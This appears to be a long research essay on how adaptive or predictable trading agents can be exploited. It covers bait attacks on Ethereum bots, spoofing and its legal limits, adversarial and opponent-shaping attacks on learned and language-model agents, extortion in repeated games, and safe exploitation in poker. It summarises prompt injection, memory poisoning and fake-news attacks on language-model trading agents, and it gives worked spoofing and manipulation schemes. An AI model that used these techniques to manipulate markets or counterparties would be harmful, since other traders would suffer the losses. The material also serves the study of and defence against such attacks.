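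Larger sums have changed hands on Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency trades. Computers called validators add trades to the ledger in batches called blocks, about every 12 seconds. Many trades are visible before they take effect, and bots compete to profit from them. *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) explains the most common method, the sandwich attack. The bot sees that someone is about to buy a coin, buys it first, and sells it right after that person's purchase pushes the price up. It can take more from people whose settings allow a worse price, so those settings work much like a disclosed reservation price.

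A bot that pursues every such opportunity is predictable too, so someone can bait it with a fake one. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used bait to take about $25 million from bots in around 12 seconds. According to the indictment, as described in CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024), they set up 16 validators, targeted three traders who ran bots, and used test transactions to learn how those bots traded. They then proposed at least eight transactions that they knew the bots would try to exploit. Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* reports that the bots responded by spending about $25 million on coins that few people trade.

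The brothers used their knowledge of the bots' habits to get them to buy, but they also needed a software bug to profit. The bots planned to sell the coins again within the same block, so the bait alone would have given them their usual profit. The bug was in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use to obtain ready-made blocks. It let the brothers see a block's contents early and alter the transactions, which left the bots holding coins they could hardly resell.

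Prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud and related offences in May 2024, and a jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires, according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Prosecutors had pointed to false data that the brothers sent to a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. But *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) says the false data did not affect how the relay behaved.

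Clarke didn't rule that such conduct is always lawful. She wrote that the question was not whether it was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't invoked. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use and none of the safeguards of regulated markets.

Someone also baited Jaredfromsubway, a bot linked to about 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks between November 2024 and October 2025. Torpey reports that the attacker spent weeks creating 66 counterfeit coins and fake markets that looked profitable to a sandwich bot. To trade there, the bot had to give the attacker's programs permission to spend its coins. The early trades used up each permission at once, which made the arrangement look harmless. Later ones left part of it unused, and in June 2026 the attacker used the leftover permissions to take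 about $7.5 million in real coins. (Antipov (2026), in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, gives the loss as $15 million.)

This attack depended more directly on the bot's habits than the brothers' scheme did, because it apparently needed no bug in the underlying contracts and no stolen password. But the attacker took the money through spending permissions rather than a better price, which is closer to theft than to shrewd trading. Clarke's reasoning might not protect the attacker, because some of the coins imitated well-known ones, and a court could treat that as misrepresentation.

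### Spoofing and the legal line

A spoofer tries to move the price with orders that never lead to a trade, whereas the Norwegian traders bought real shares. Exchanges publish an order book, which lists unmatched offers to buy and sell, and many programs use it to predict prices. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes spoofing as placing large orders on one side of the book to trigger trades on the other.

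Suppose an order book shows orders to buy 1,000 shares and orders to sell 1,000, and a program raises its buying price by $0.10 whenever buy orders make up more than 80% of the total. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares places fake orders to buy 5,000 at slightly below the highest buying price. Buy orders now account for 6,000 of the 7,000 shares, or 86%, so the program raises its price. The trader sells it the 1,000 shares for an extra $100 and cancels the fake orders.

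But if a genuine seller arrives before the trader cancels, the trader could end up with 5,000 unwanted shares, and a $0.02 fall in their price would wipe out the gain. Placing the fake orders further from the best price reduces this risk, but probably makes them less effective. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a simulator study of compliance controls for trading agents, checked its estimates in a second market simulator. Displayed orders had about the expected effect on prices when they were small and close to the best price, and less effect otherwise.

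Cancelling an order is legal, and market makers do it constantly. Spoofing depends on the trader's intention when placing the order. Since 2010, US law on futures trading has prohibited bids and offers that a trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. The Norwegian law, which follows a 2003 EU directive, instead prohibits orders and trades that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A spoofer's orders do this because they show an interest in buying that doesn't exist.

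A trader who predicts a rival's next order from public information and trades ahead of it sends no false signal. The Norwegian method falls between this and sending a false signal. The traders made real purchases and risked their own money, but they made the small purchases only to get the program to react. Norway's Supreme Court held that real trades can still be manipulation. It also acknowledged that a literal reading of the legal definition would ban common practices, such as splitting a large order into small ones to hide its size.

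The judgment cites a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an artificial price doesn't have to last for any minimum time to count as manipulation. In that case, a trader pushed a share's price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares at that price. The price soon settled at €80.15.

A counterparty on a regulated exchange can't rely on either acquittal. Clarke's decision rested partly on the absence of market rules, and the Norwegian majority gave weight to how small the traders were, so a large firm that did the same thing every day could be convicted. The EU has also since replaced the directive on which the Norwegian law was based.

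### Opponents trained against learned traders

Timber Hill's program followed rules that a person could work out. Other trading programs learn their policies from data, and researchers have looked for trades that mislead these programs. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) showed in a toy market that slight, deliberate changes to the data such programs read can hurt some participants. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) used a simple market simulation to predict how an attacker's orders would change the order book that the target program reads. The simulation has to track each order, because a filled order disappears from later snapshots of the book.

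In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an opponent against a fixed target, as Gleave and colleagues had with simulated robots. The opponent and target traded in the same simulated stock market, and the opponent was rewarded for increasing its own wealth and for changing the target's decisions with its orders. The attack reduced the profits of a basic reinforcement-learning trader by 139.4%, turning its profit into a loss. It reduced profits by 93.7% for a trader that combined three learning methods and by 85.5% for a program from an industrial partner.

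These figures show that trades alone can do serious damage to a learned trader. But they measure the target's losses rather than the opponent's profit, and an opponent rewarded for disruption may give up some profit to cause it. The training also required more information than a real market provides. The opponent saw what the target did in each situation, and its reward depended on the probabilities the target gave to its possible actions. On an exchange, someone would need a copy of the target to get those probabilities.

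*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) describes an experiment whose main aim was to profit from a program that splits a large order into equal pieces and trades them at regular intervals, so that its trades move the price less. In one version, the program trades one share per second for 300 seconds. If it is buying, anyone who recognises the pattern after 100 seconds knows that it will buy about 200 more shares, and can buy before the price rises.

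The opponent was a market maker that used reinforcement learning. Before it had trained against the order-splitting program, it kept trading against the program's steady flow of orders, which moved the price. When the program traded most heavily, the market maker's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by how much returns vary) fell to below −90, from 129 without the program. A predictable program can therefore cause losses for a counterparty that hasn't noticed the pattern.

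During training, the researchers told the market maker whether the program was present and whether it was buying or selling. The market maker learned to profit from the price movement, but the program's trading costs didn't clearly increase, so the extra profit may have come from other traders in the simulation. The market maker's learning was also incomplete. It typically held 6 shares while the program was buying, as expected, but it also held 4 while the program was selling, when it should have reduced its holdings.

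An opponent trained in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) tested a market simulator trained on trading data. Simple strategies that began and ended with no shares made unrealistically large profits by exploiting how the simulated market responded to their orders. Profits from simulated trading therefore need checking in a second simulator or a real market.

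### Language-model traders

There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a counterparty learning how a language-model trader places its orders and profiting by trading against it. Researchers have mostly studied other attacks. For example, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes hiding instructions in the text an agent receives and planting misleading content in its memory.

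Most of the experiments feed such agents false information. In *TradeTrap* (2025), fabricated news and tampered data led agents to trade more often, put their money in fewer assets and lose heavily. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) planted plausible social-media posts in the material that teams of agents read, which sharply reduced their returns relative to risk. Some ways of organising the teams limited the damage.

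A counterparty could buy a share, post false good news about it and sell to the agents that respond. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) found that one false story can push many language-model agents to trade in the same direction. But the study replayed the agents' decisions against past market data and left out the effect of their own orders on prices, so it can't show how much the counterparty would earn.

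Tests on past data also can't reveal whether agents are vulnerable to opposing trades, because historical prices don't respond to anyone's orders. Testing for this requires a simulated market with an active opponent. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) cites an experiment close to this, a 2025 study by Byrd in which a trading program trained by reinforcement learning could influence its counterparties with the help of a language model that wrote its messages. *TradeGauntlet* tried using a language model as the manipulator in only one run, and the model refused to take part.

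## Agents that keep learning and can be steered

Most of the exploits so far depended on a target that stayed the same. The cyclic attack won less often after KataGo's developers trained the program on it, and the Norwegian traders stopped profiting when Timber Hill changed its program. An agent that adjusts after every bad result ought to be harder to exploit, but an opponent who knows its rule for adjusting can choose moves that steer its later behaviour. If a buyer's software returns to whichever shop has given it the best deals, a shop can offer bargains for a month and then raise its prices.

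### Regret and swap regret

Researchers judge a learning rule by its regret, which compares the agent's earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight:

regret = total payoff from always playing the best single action − total payoff the agent received

Regret compares what an agent earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same opponent moves. If an agent earned 40 over 100 rounds, and always playing rock would have earned 55, its regret is at least 15. Under a no-regret rule, average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. Many common no-regret rules are mean-based, that is, the agent hardly ever picks an action that would have earned much less than the best one so far.

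Swap regret is a stricter measure. It measures how much more the agent could have earned by switching to another action in every round where it played rock. It does the same for paper and scissors, then adds up the shortfalls. An agent can have no regret overall and still have large swap regret.

### Earning more than a commitment would

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out how much an opponent can earn from a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, or commitment value, which is the most the opponent could earn by announcing its policy first if the agent then chose a best response. The commitment value is never lower than the opponent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher.

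Under mild assumptions, an opponent can secure roughly the commitment value against any no-regret learner without announcing its policy. It plays the same policy every round, and the agent learns the best response. In a zero-sum game, the commitment value is the value of the game, and the opponent can't get more than that in the long run, so a no-regret rule eventually protects a rock-paper-scissors player. The opponent also can't get more than the commitment value from an agent with only two actions.

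With three actions it sometimes can. The table adapts an example from Deng and colleagues. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most zero. The commitment value is therefore zero.

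Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds. By then Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. The opponent then switches to Bottom, and Left loses 1 a round, so after 50 rounds the learner moves to Right. Middle would earn 1 a round against Bottom, but its total would take all 500 rounds of Bottom to get back to 0, so the learner stays on Right. The opponent collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

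The learner earns zero in total and could not have earned more by playing any single action in every round, so it has no regret. But its swap regret is 450, because playing Middle would have earned it 1 in each round where it played Right.

The same plan works against any mean-based rule, so the opponent doesn't need to know which one the agent uses, but it must know the agent's payoffs and when to stop. If the opponent kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the agent would switch to Middle and the opponent would start losing 2 a round.

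Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret can't be exploited in this way. In the rounds where such a learner plays Right, Right must be close to the best response to the opponent's average play in those rounds. The opponent therefore does no better in those rounds than if it had committed to that average, and the same is true for every other action the learner plays.

### Selling to a learning buyer

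Two years earlier, in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) had found the same weakness in a market. They were thinking of online advertising, where advertisers bid repeatedly for the same search terms. They cite evidence that most bidding on Microsoft's Bing was consistent with no-regret learning, and note that search engines don't usually publish how they set minimum prices.

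In one example, a seller offers one item per round to the same buyer. The item is worth $0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $0.25 per round on average, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

The seller instead lets the buyer bid either $1 or nothing. For the first 600 rounds, a $1 bid wins the item free. After that, the winner pays $1. The buyer uses a mean-based rule and keeps a separate tally for each value the item can have. When the item is worth $0.50, bidding $1 gains $0.50 per round in the first half and loses $0.50 per round in the second, so the tally stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps overpaying. When the item is worth $0.25, the tally reaches zero at round 800 and the buyer stops bidding. The seller collects $200 between rounds 601 and 800 and another $200 from the half of the remaining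 400 rounds in which the item is worth $0.50, for a total of $400.

The buyer ends up with a surplus of $150, but it would have had $300 if it had taken the free items and then stopped bidding. It would also have got $150 at a fixed price of $0.50, so the seller's extra $100 comes partly from selling more items. By offering more bids and timing the changes carefully, a seller can take nearly all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer, without knowing how often each value occurs.

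These figures assume that the items cost the seller nothing. Under the scheme the seller hands over 1,000 items, while a fixed price of $1 earns $300 from selling only 300 items. If each item costs the seller more than about 14 cents, the scheme is less profitable than the fixed price. The scheme therefore suits advertising space better than physical goods. The seller also risks the buyer leaving once the free period ends.

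A buyer can block this scheme by never bidding more than the item is worth to it. But the seller can still earn $350 by setting a minimum bid of $0.50 for 400 rounds and then lowering it to $0.25. When the item is worth $1, the buyer has gained so much from bidding $0.50 that it keeps bidding that amount, although $0.25 would now be enough.

Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning rule against which no selling strategy earns significantly more than the best fixed price. Under this rule, the buyer checks whether it would have done better by acting as if the item were worth less to it. In the first scheme, a buyer with a value of $0.50 would notice that it would have done better to stop at round 800, as it did when the value was $0.25. The buyer's original behaviour is less foolish than it may look, because a buyer that doesn't know the seller's plan can't tell whether a run of high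 prices is temporary.

### What safer learning rules leave open

Later work supports choosing rules with no swap regret. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) notes that opponents can manipulate many standard no-regret rules, including Multiplicative Weights, which raises the probability of actions that have done well. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), no other rule does at least as well as a no-swap-regret rule in the long run against every opponent and better against some.

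But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the opponent's earnings may fall towards the commitment value very slowly, so the protection can take a long time to arrive. It also shows that stronger conditions are needed when players have private information or a game has several moves, and most negotiations have both.

The guarantee also covers only one learner at a time. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which two learners each want to match an opponent's choice of 0 or 1, while the opponent wants the learners to choose differently. Both learners use a rule with no swap regret and see the same history, so their probabilities are always the same, but they draw their actions independently. If the opponent keeps those probabilities near one half, the learners differ about half the time. The learners could prevent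 this by agreeing to make the same choice. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) uses a different game to show that an opponent facing several learners can also do worse than it would by committing openly to a strategy.

An opponent that doesn't know the agent's payoffs has to find the best strategy to commit to by trial and error. In one example from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions if the agent is a mean-based learner, but much more slowly if the agent has no swap regret. Having no swap regret limits how much an opponent can take from the agent, but it may also make it easier for the opponent to find out how to take that much.

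In bargaining, that much may be nearly everything. In the game of splitting 100 units at a cost of 30 each, an opponent that always demands 69 leaves the learner 31, a surplus of 1, and accepting is better than refusing. A no-regret learner will come to accept, and the opponent will keep 39 of the 40 units of surplus. No swap regret doesn't change this, because the opponent is earning only its commitment value. (The agent could instead commit to a minimum of its own, which is a defence but not a form of learning.)

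### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Minimising regret can also hurt an agent when its opponent reacts to its moves. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more against any fixed sequence of opposing moves, so a no-regret learner choosing between the two moves ends up defecting almost every time. Against an opponent that retaliates, it then gets 1 per round when it could have had 3.

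An agent can avoid this trap by adjusting its whole strategy to raise its long-run average, but Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way to exploit such an agent. Their extorter looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
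| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, these probabilities force a fixed relation between the average scores, whatever the other player does:

extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (other player's score − 1)

The extorter gets three times as much as the other player of anything above the mutual-defection payoff. The other player can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. If it does, the extorter's own rate of cooperation, x, settles where

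x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

which gives x = 7/11. The extorter then averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Both beat the 1 they would get from constant defection, but the cooperator gets much less than the 3 available from mutual cooperation.

Press and Dyson simulated a player that improved its score in small steps against a harsher extorter, with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the player ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extorter 3.94 and the player 1.59. They have no general proof that this always happens. A longer memory wouldn't help the player, because the extorter reacts only to the last round. The extorter doesn't need to study the player and can leave its strategy running unattended.

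The other player can refuse by always defecting. Both scores then fall to 1, a loss of about 0.91 per round for that player and 2.73 for the extorter. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter might notice and offer better terms, so the player gains nothing by refusing an unattended program.

People often refuse anyway. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program, without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Half played an extorter, and half played a generous program that rewarded cooperation but never tried to come out ahead. The extorters beat their human opponents on average but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extorter, which also used a factor of 3, made €0.192 per round, while the strongly generous program made €0.237. Students cooperated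 in 34.2% of rounds against extorters and 67.7% against generous programs.

That result may depend on how people feel about their opponent. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew they were playing a computer and had longer to learn. Extortion then earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. An AI agent that only maximises its own score has no sense of fairness to make it refuse to give in, so it is closer than the students were to the player Press and Dyson had in mind.

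Extorters do badly against each other. If each enforces a factor of 3 on the other, both can only score 1. The game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised this problem in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. They pointed out that a successful strategy attracts imitators, so extorters would meet each other more and more often. In the same discussion, Dyson described a computer tournament in which an extorter won many of its matches but finished with a low total score. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies a class of fixed strategies that also make extortion unprofitable. Against them, an extorter earns less the more it demands, so its best choice is an even split.

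### Language models that adapt

A language model with frozen parameters can still adapt within a conversation, because each reply depends on everything that came before. But the way it adapts is also fixed, so a counterparty can study it on a copy of the model. If the agent remembers earlier deals, a returning counterparty can also shape its behaviour over many deals.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this kind of adaptation can be exploited. They trained a small sequence model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against many randomly chosen strategies, until it could recognise an opponent's strategy within a 100-round game and respond well. They then froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two of these extorters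 kept learning against each other, they became more cooperative. This suggests that retaliation from another learner can turn extortion into cooperation, but a frozen target can't retaliate by learning. The models were built for this one game and far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

Experiments with actual language models show a simpler weakness. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) matched open models, including ones with 7 to 12 billion parameters, against the four programs from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment in 30-round games. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after the other side defected. An opponent could earn up to 5 a round from such a model just by defecting, without having to steer it with a careful mix of rewards and punishments. Reasoning models focused on short-term gains and tended to abandon cooperation, which makes them hard to extort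 but also means they miss the benefits of a good partner.

Reminding several of the reasoning models to maximise their total payoff over all rounds made them cooperate more in response to cooperation. Jung and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and it is one when the partner is fair. But against a fixed extorter, a model that pursued this goal perfectly would cooperate fully and accept a payoff of 1.91.

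Other models are less forgiving. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4, now an old model, defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by the other side. Defecting against such an agent earns 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but both sides then get 1 in every later round, so a counterparty gains by defecting only in the last round. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even in hostile groups, where this badly hurt their results.

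Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, found that language models often had low regret in repeated decisions and games, although GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. Under certain assumptions about the people who wrote the training data, they link this behaviour to follow-the-perturbed-leader, a rule that picks the best action so far after adding random noise. That rule is mean-based, so the plan of Deng and colleagues would work against an agent that followed it closely. But the link is theoretical, and low regret in an experiment doesn't show how much an exploiter could earn.

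The largest measured gains were made against a target that updated its parameters as it played. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used two copies of gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. One copy, the target, trained after every 20-round game to increase its own payoff. The other, the shaper, trained only after every five games, on its total payoff across them, so it could learn to give up some payoff early if that changed how the target played later. The shaper saw the moves but not the target's parameters.

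The table compares the average payoff per round with the result when two ordinary learners trained together.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the target cooperating, and then almost stopped cooperating. The target earned far less than the payoff of 1 it could have had by always defecting. The shaper did about as well against targets that started out less cooperative.

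A no-regret learner couldn't have kept losing like this. In matching pennies, the shaper ended up choosing heads and tails about equally often, so a target that always chose heads would have broken even against the same moves. The actual target lost 0.99 a round, a regret of nearly 1 per round. The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can leave a learner worse off than if it had stopped learning and always played one move, but it doesn't show that every learner can be exploited this badly.

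It also involved one small model choosing between two moves, without any conversation. Most deployed agents don't retrain on their own dealings, so the method doesn't apply to them directly. If a developer trained a model on its past negotiations, a counterparty that supplied many of them could try to shape the next version. The method can also benefit both sides. In a game where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each because they usually settled for hares. With a shaper present, both earned 3.96.

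## How far to exploit without becoming exploitable

A counterparty that adapts to its target is learning from the target's behaviour, so the target can manipulate it too. In poker, a player can deliberately fold too often until the other player starts bluffing at every opportunity, and then call the bluffs. People used fake trades to bait Ethereum's sandwich bots in a similar way. An exploiter can also lose without being trapped, if its model of the target is wrong or the target has changed.

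Researchers have therefore looked for strategies between a best response, which can lose heavily if its model of the opponent is wrong, and equilibrium play, which is safe but gives up most of the possible gain from exploitation. Most of this work covers two-player zero-sum games.

### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

Against the agent that plays rock 40% of the time, paper gains an average of 0.1 per round, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.1. An exploiter who starts from the even mix should drop scissors first, because switching a round from scissors to paper gains 0.2, while switching from rock to paper gains only 0.1.

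Replacing all the scissors with paper gives a mix of one-third rock and two-thirds paper, which earns 0.067 per round. The opponent that does best against this mix always plays scissors. It wins two rounds in three on average and loses the rest, so the mix has an exploitability of 0.33.

| Exploiter's strategy | Gain per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.067 | 0.33 |
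| Coin flip: always-paper with probability two thirds, otherwise the even mix | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| Always paper | 0.10 | 1 |

The exploiter can get two thirds of the profit with one third of the exploitability. Pursuing the remaining 0.033 of profit adds 0.67 to its exploitability.

The coin flip is the obvious compromise, and *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses it as a baseline. Here it carries twice the risk for the same profit, because it still plays scissors in a ninth of rounds. Scissors loses money to this target, so the coin flip has to play more paper to make up for it.

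The best strategy depends on how likely it is that the apparent rock-lover is really an opponent who knows the exploiter's strategy and will play the best reply to it. If that chance is below 4.8%, always playing paper earns the most on average. Between 4.8% and 16.7%, the mix of rock and paper does best. Above 16.7%, the exploiter should stick to the even mix. A bias this small is therefore worth exploiting only if the exploiter is more than 83% sure it is real.

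### Restricted responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, turned the same reasoning into a method for large games. They modify the game so that a hidden coin toss decides how the opponent plays each hand. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise it plays freely, knowing the exploiter's strategy. The exploiter's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response, or restricted response for short. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model.

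The exploiter's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is the one that maximises

p × (gain against the model) − (1 − p) × exploitability

where the gain is what the strategy wins beyond the value of the game. It follows that no other strategy with the same exploitability, or less, earns more against the model, since it would then score higher. The formula also limits the risk. Ordinary equilibrium play scores at least zero, so the restricted response must too, and therefore

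exploitability ≤ p / (1 − p) × (gain against the model)

At p = 0.5, for example, the exploiter can never risk more than it stands to gain if the model is right.

Johanson and colleagues compared restricted responses with best responses in limit hold'em. They typically modelled each target from five million hands it played against an opponent who never folds. They chose p so that each restricted response was exploitable for about 100 mbb/g. The table compares the strategies they built to exploit A60, a badly flawed program, with a near-equilibrium program.

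| Strategy | Win against A60 (mbb/g) | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to the same model | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response won just over a quarter as much from A60 as the best response did, but still six times as much as near-equilibrium play. The best response to A60 lost to every other program. Even A60, a weak program that the near-equilibrium program beats easily, beat all six of the best responses aimed at other programs.

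Restricted responses also work better when the target has changed slightly. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. A best response built for the first won 75 mbb/g against the second, while one built for the second won 106. For restricted responses, the figures were 105 and 111. A counterparty whose target runs on a regularly updated model might therefore lose little by giving up the last part of the profit, as long as each update is small.

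### When the data are thin

With a single value of p, a counterparty trusts every part of the model equally, even though it sees some situations thousands of times and others never. In these experiments, the models' default for any situation nobody had observed was that the target always calls, so a restricted response may be built to exploit a habit there is no evidence for.

Johanson and Bowling tested this against a program that plays slightly too aggressively. When they had observed fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable, and the response did worse than an equilibrium strategy that ignored the data. Hands in which the program played a copy of itself were no use, because they left too many situations unobserved.

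Their solution, the data-biased response, gives each situation its own probability of following the model. In one version, this is

P × n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of times the exploiter has seen the target act in that situation and P is a maximum that the exploiter chooses. With P set to 1, the exploiter trusts the model 50% after one observation and 90% after nine. In a situation it has never seen, it assumes the opponent will play as damagingly as possible.

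Johanson and Bowling tested a similar rule, in which trust rises steadily over the first ten observations. It worked with any amount of data. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, the exploiter gained very little but took on little extra risk. The rule also made hands from the target's games against itself useful.

In these experiments, the exploiter saw both players' cards after every hand. Real opponents hide their cards when they fold, which can make the data misleading as well as scarce. Guo (2026) points out in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that an observer who counts only the hands whose cards were shown will conclude that the target never folds, no matter how many hands they watch.

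The exploiter can work out the missing folds from how often each card is dealt. If the target should have held a strong card in 500 hands and showed one in 350, it folded the other 150. But this works only if the target shows its cards whenever it doesn't fold, so the exploiter has to stay in the hand until the end, sometimes with bad cards. Guo's method chooses when to stay in while keeping the exploiter's worst-case loss within a set limit. With a million hands of data, the method raised its guaranteed gain by 43%, from 0.485 to 0.692, against an opponent who folds too often in the last betting round. A counterparty that meets its target only a few hundred times can't collect that much data.

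### Risking only past winnings

Another approach is to pay for the risk out of money the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm published the main version in 2015, and Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, summarise it as tracking the profit from an opponent's mistakes and risking at most that amount. The exploiter keeps a balance that starts at zero:

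new balance = old balance + (average payoff against the opponent's actual move − value of the game)

The exploiter may only play strategies whose exploitability is no greater than its balance, which is the profit it has made from the opponent's mistakes. The balance is based on the average payoff over the exploiter's own random choices, so a lucky draw doesn't count as profit. Suppose a best response to the model could lose 1 chip per hand in the worst case. The exploiter plays its equilibrium strategy until it has gained 1 chip from the opponent's mistakes, then tries the best response for one hand. If the opponent was setting a trap, the exploiter loses the chip, which it would have kept under equilibrium play, and goes back to its equilibrium strategy. On average it still earns at least the value of the game.

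This requires an opponent who makes mistakes that lose money even against equilibrium play. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, call such mistakes gifts. Folding an unbeatable poker hand is one example. In rock-paper-scissors, playing rock too often is not a gift, because every strategy breaks even on average against an equal mix of the three moves. The exploiter's balance would therefore stay at zero, and it could never start exploiting.

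A looser rule that avoids this problem had appeared earlier in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004). It adds a small allowance to the balance every round. In rock-paper-scissors, the allowance is 1 unit in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. Over 1,000 rounds, the allowances add up to about 7.5 units, and on average the exploiter can't lose more than that in total.

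McCracken and Bowling tested the rule on 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from an international competition, all of which tried to predict their opponents. A 25th program played at random, which is perfectly safe, but it came only 20th. When they applied the rule to each of the other 24 in turn, 15 scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. The weaker programs improved most, because their predictions failed most often.

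### Checking each exploit before playing it

The methods so far control risk through the way they choose a strategy. In July 2026, Li and Huang published a method that also calculates the worst case for each finished strategy and plays the strategy only if that result is within a fixed limit. They call it a confidence-scheduled restricted response because the exploiter departs further from equilibrium as its evidence improves.

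The exploiter starts by playing an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 types of situation in Leduc hold'em, such as facing a raise with a pair. For each action in each situation, 30 in all, it calculates a range that probably contains the true frequency. It flags a habit only when the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The ranges are wide enough that the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of the 30 frequencies is at most 5%, however often the exploiter checks.

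The exploiter then builds a cautious model of its opponent. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 10% of the time in some situation, and the opponent has folded 280 times out of 1,000. The plausible range for the opponent's true folding rate is about 21% to 35%, so the exploiter assumes 21%, the smallest deviation from equilibrium that fits the data. Where it hasn't confirmed a habit, it assumes equilibrium play.

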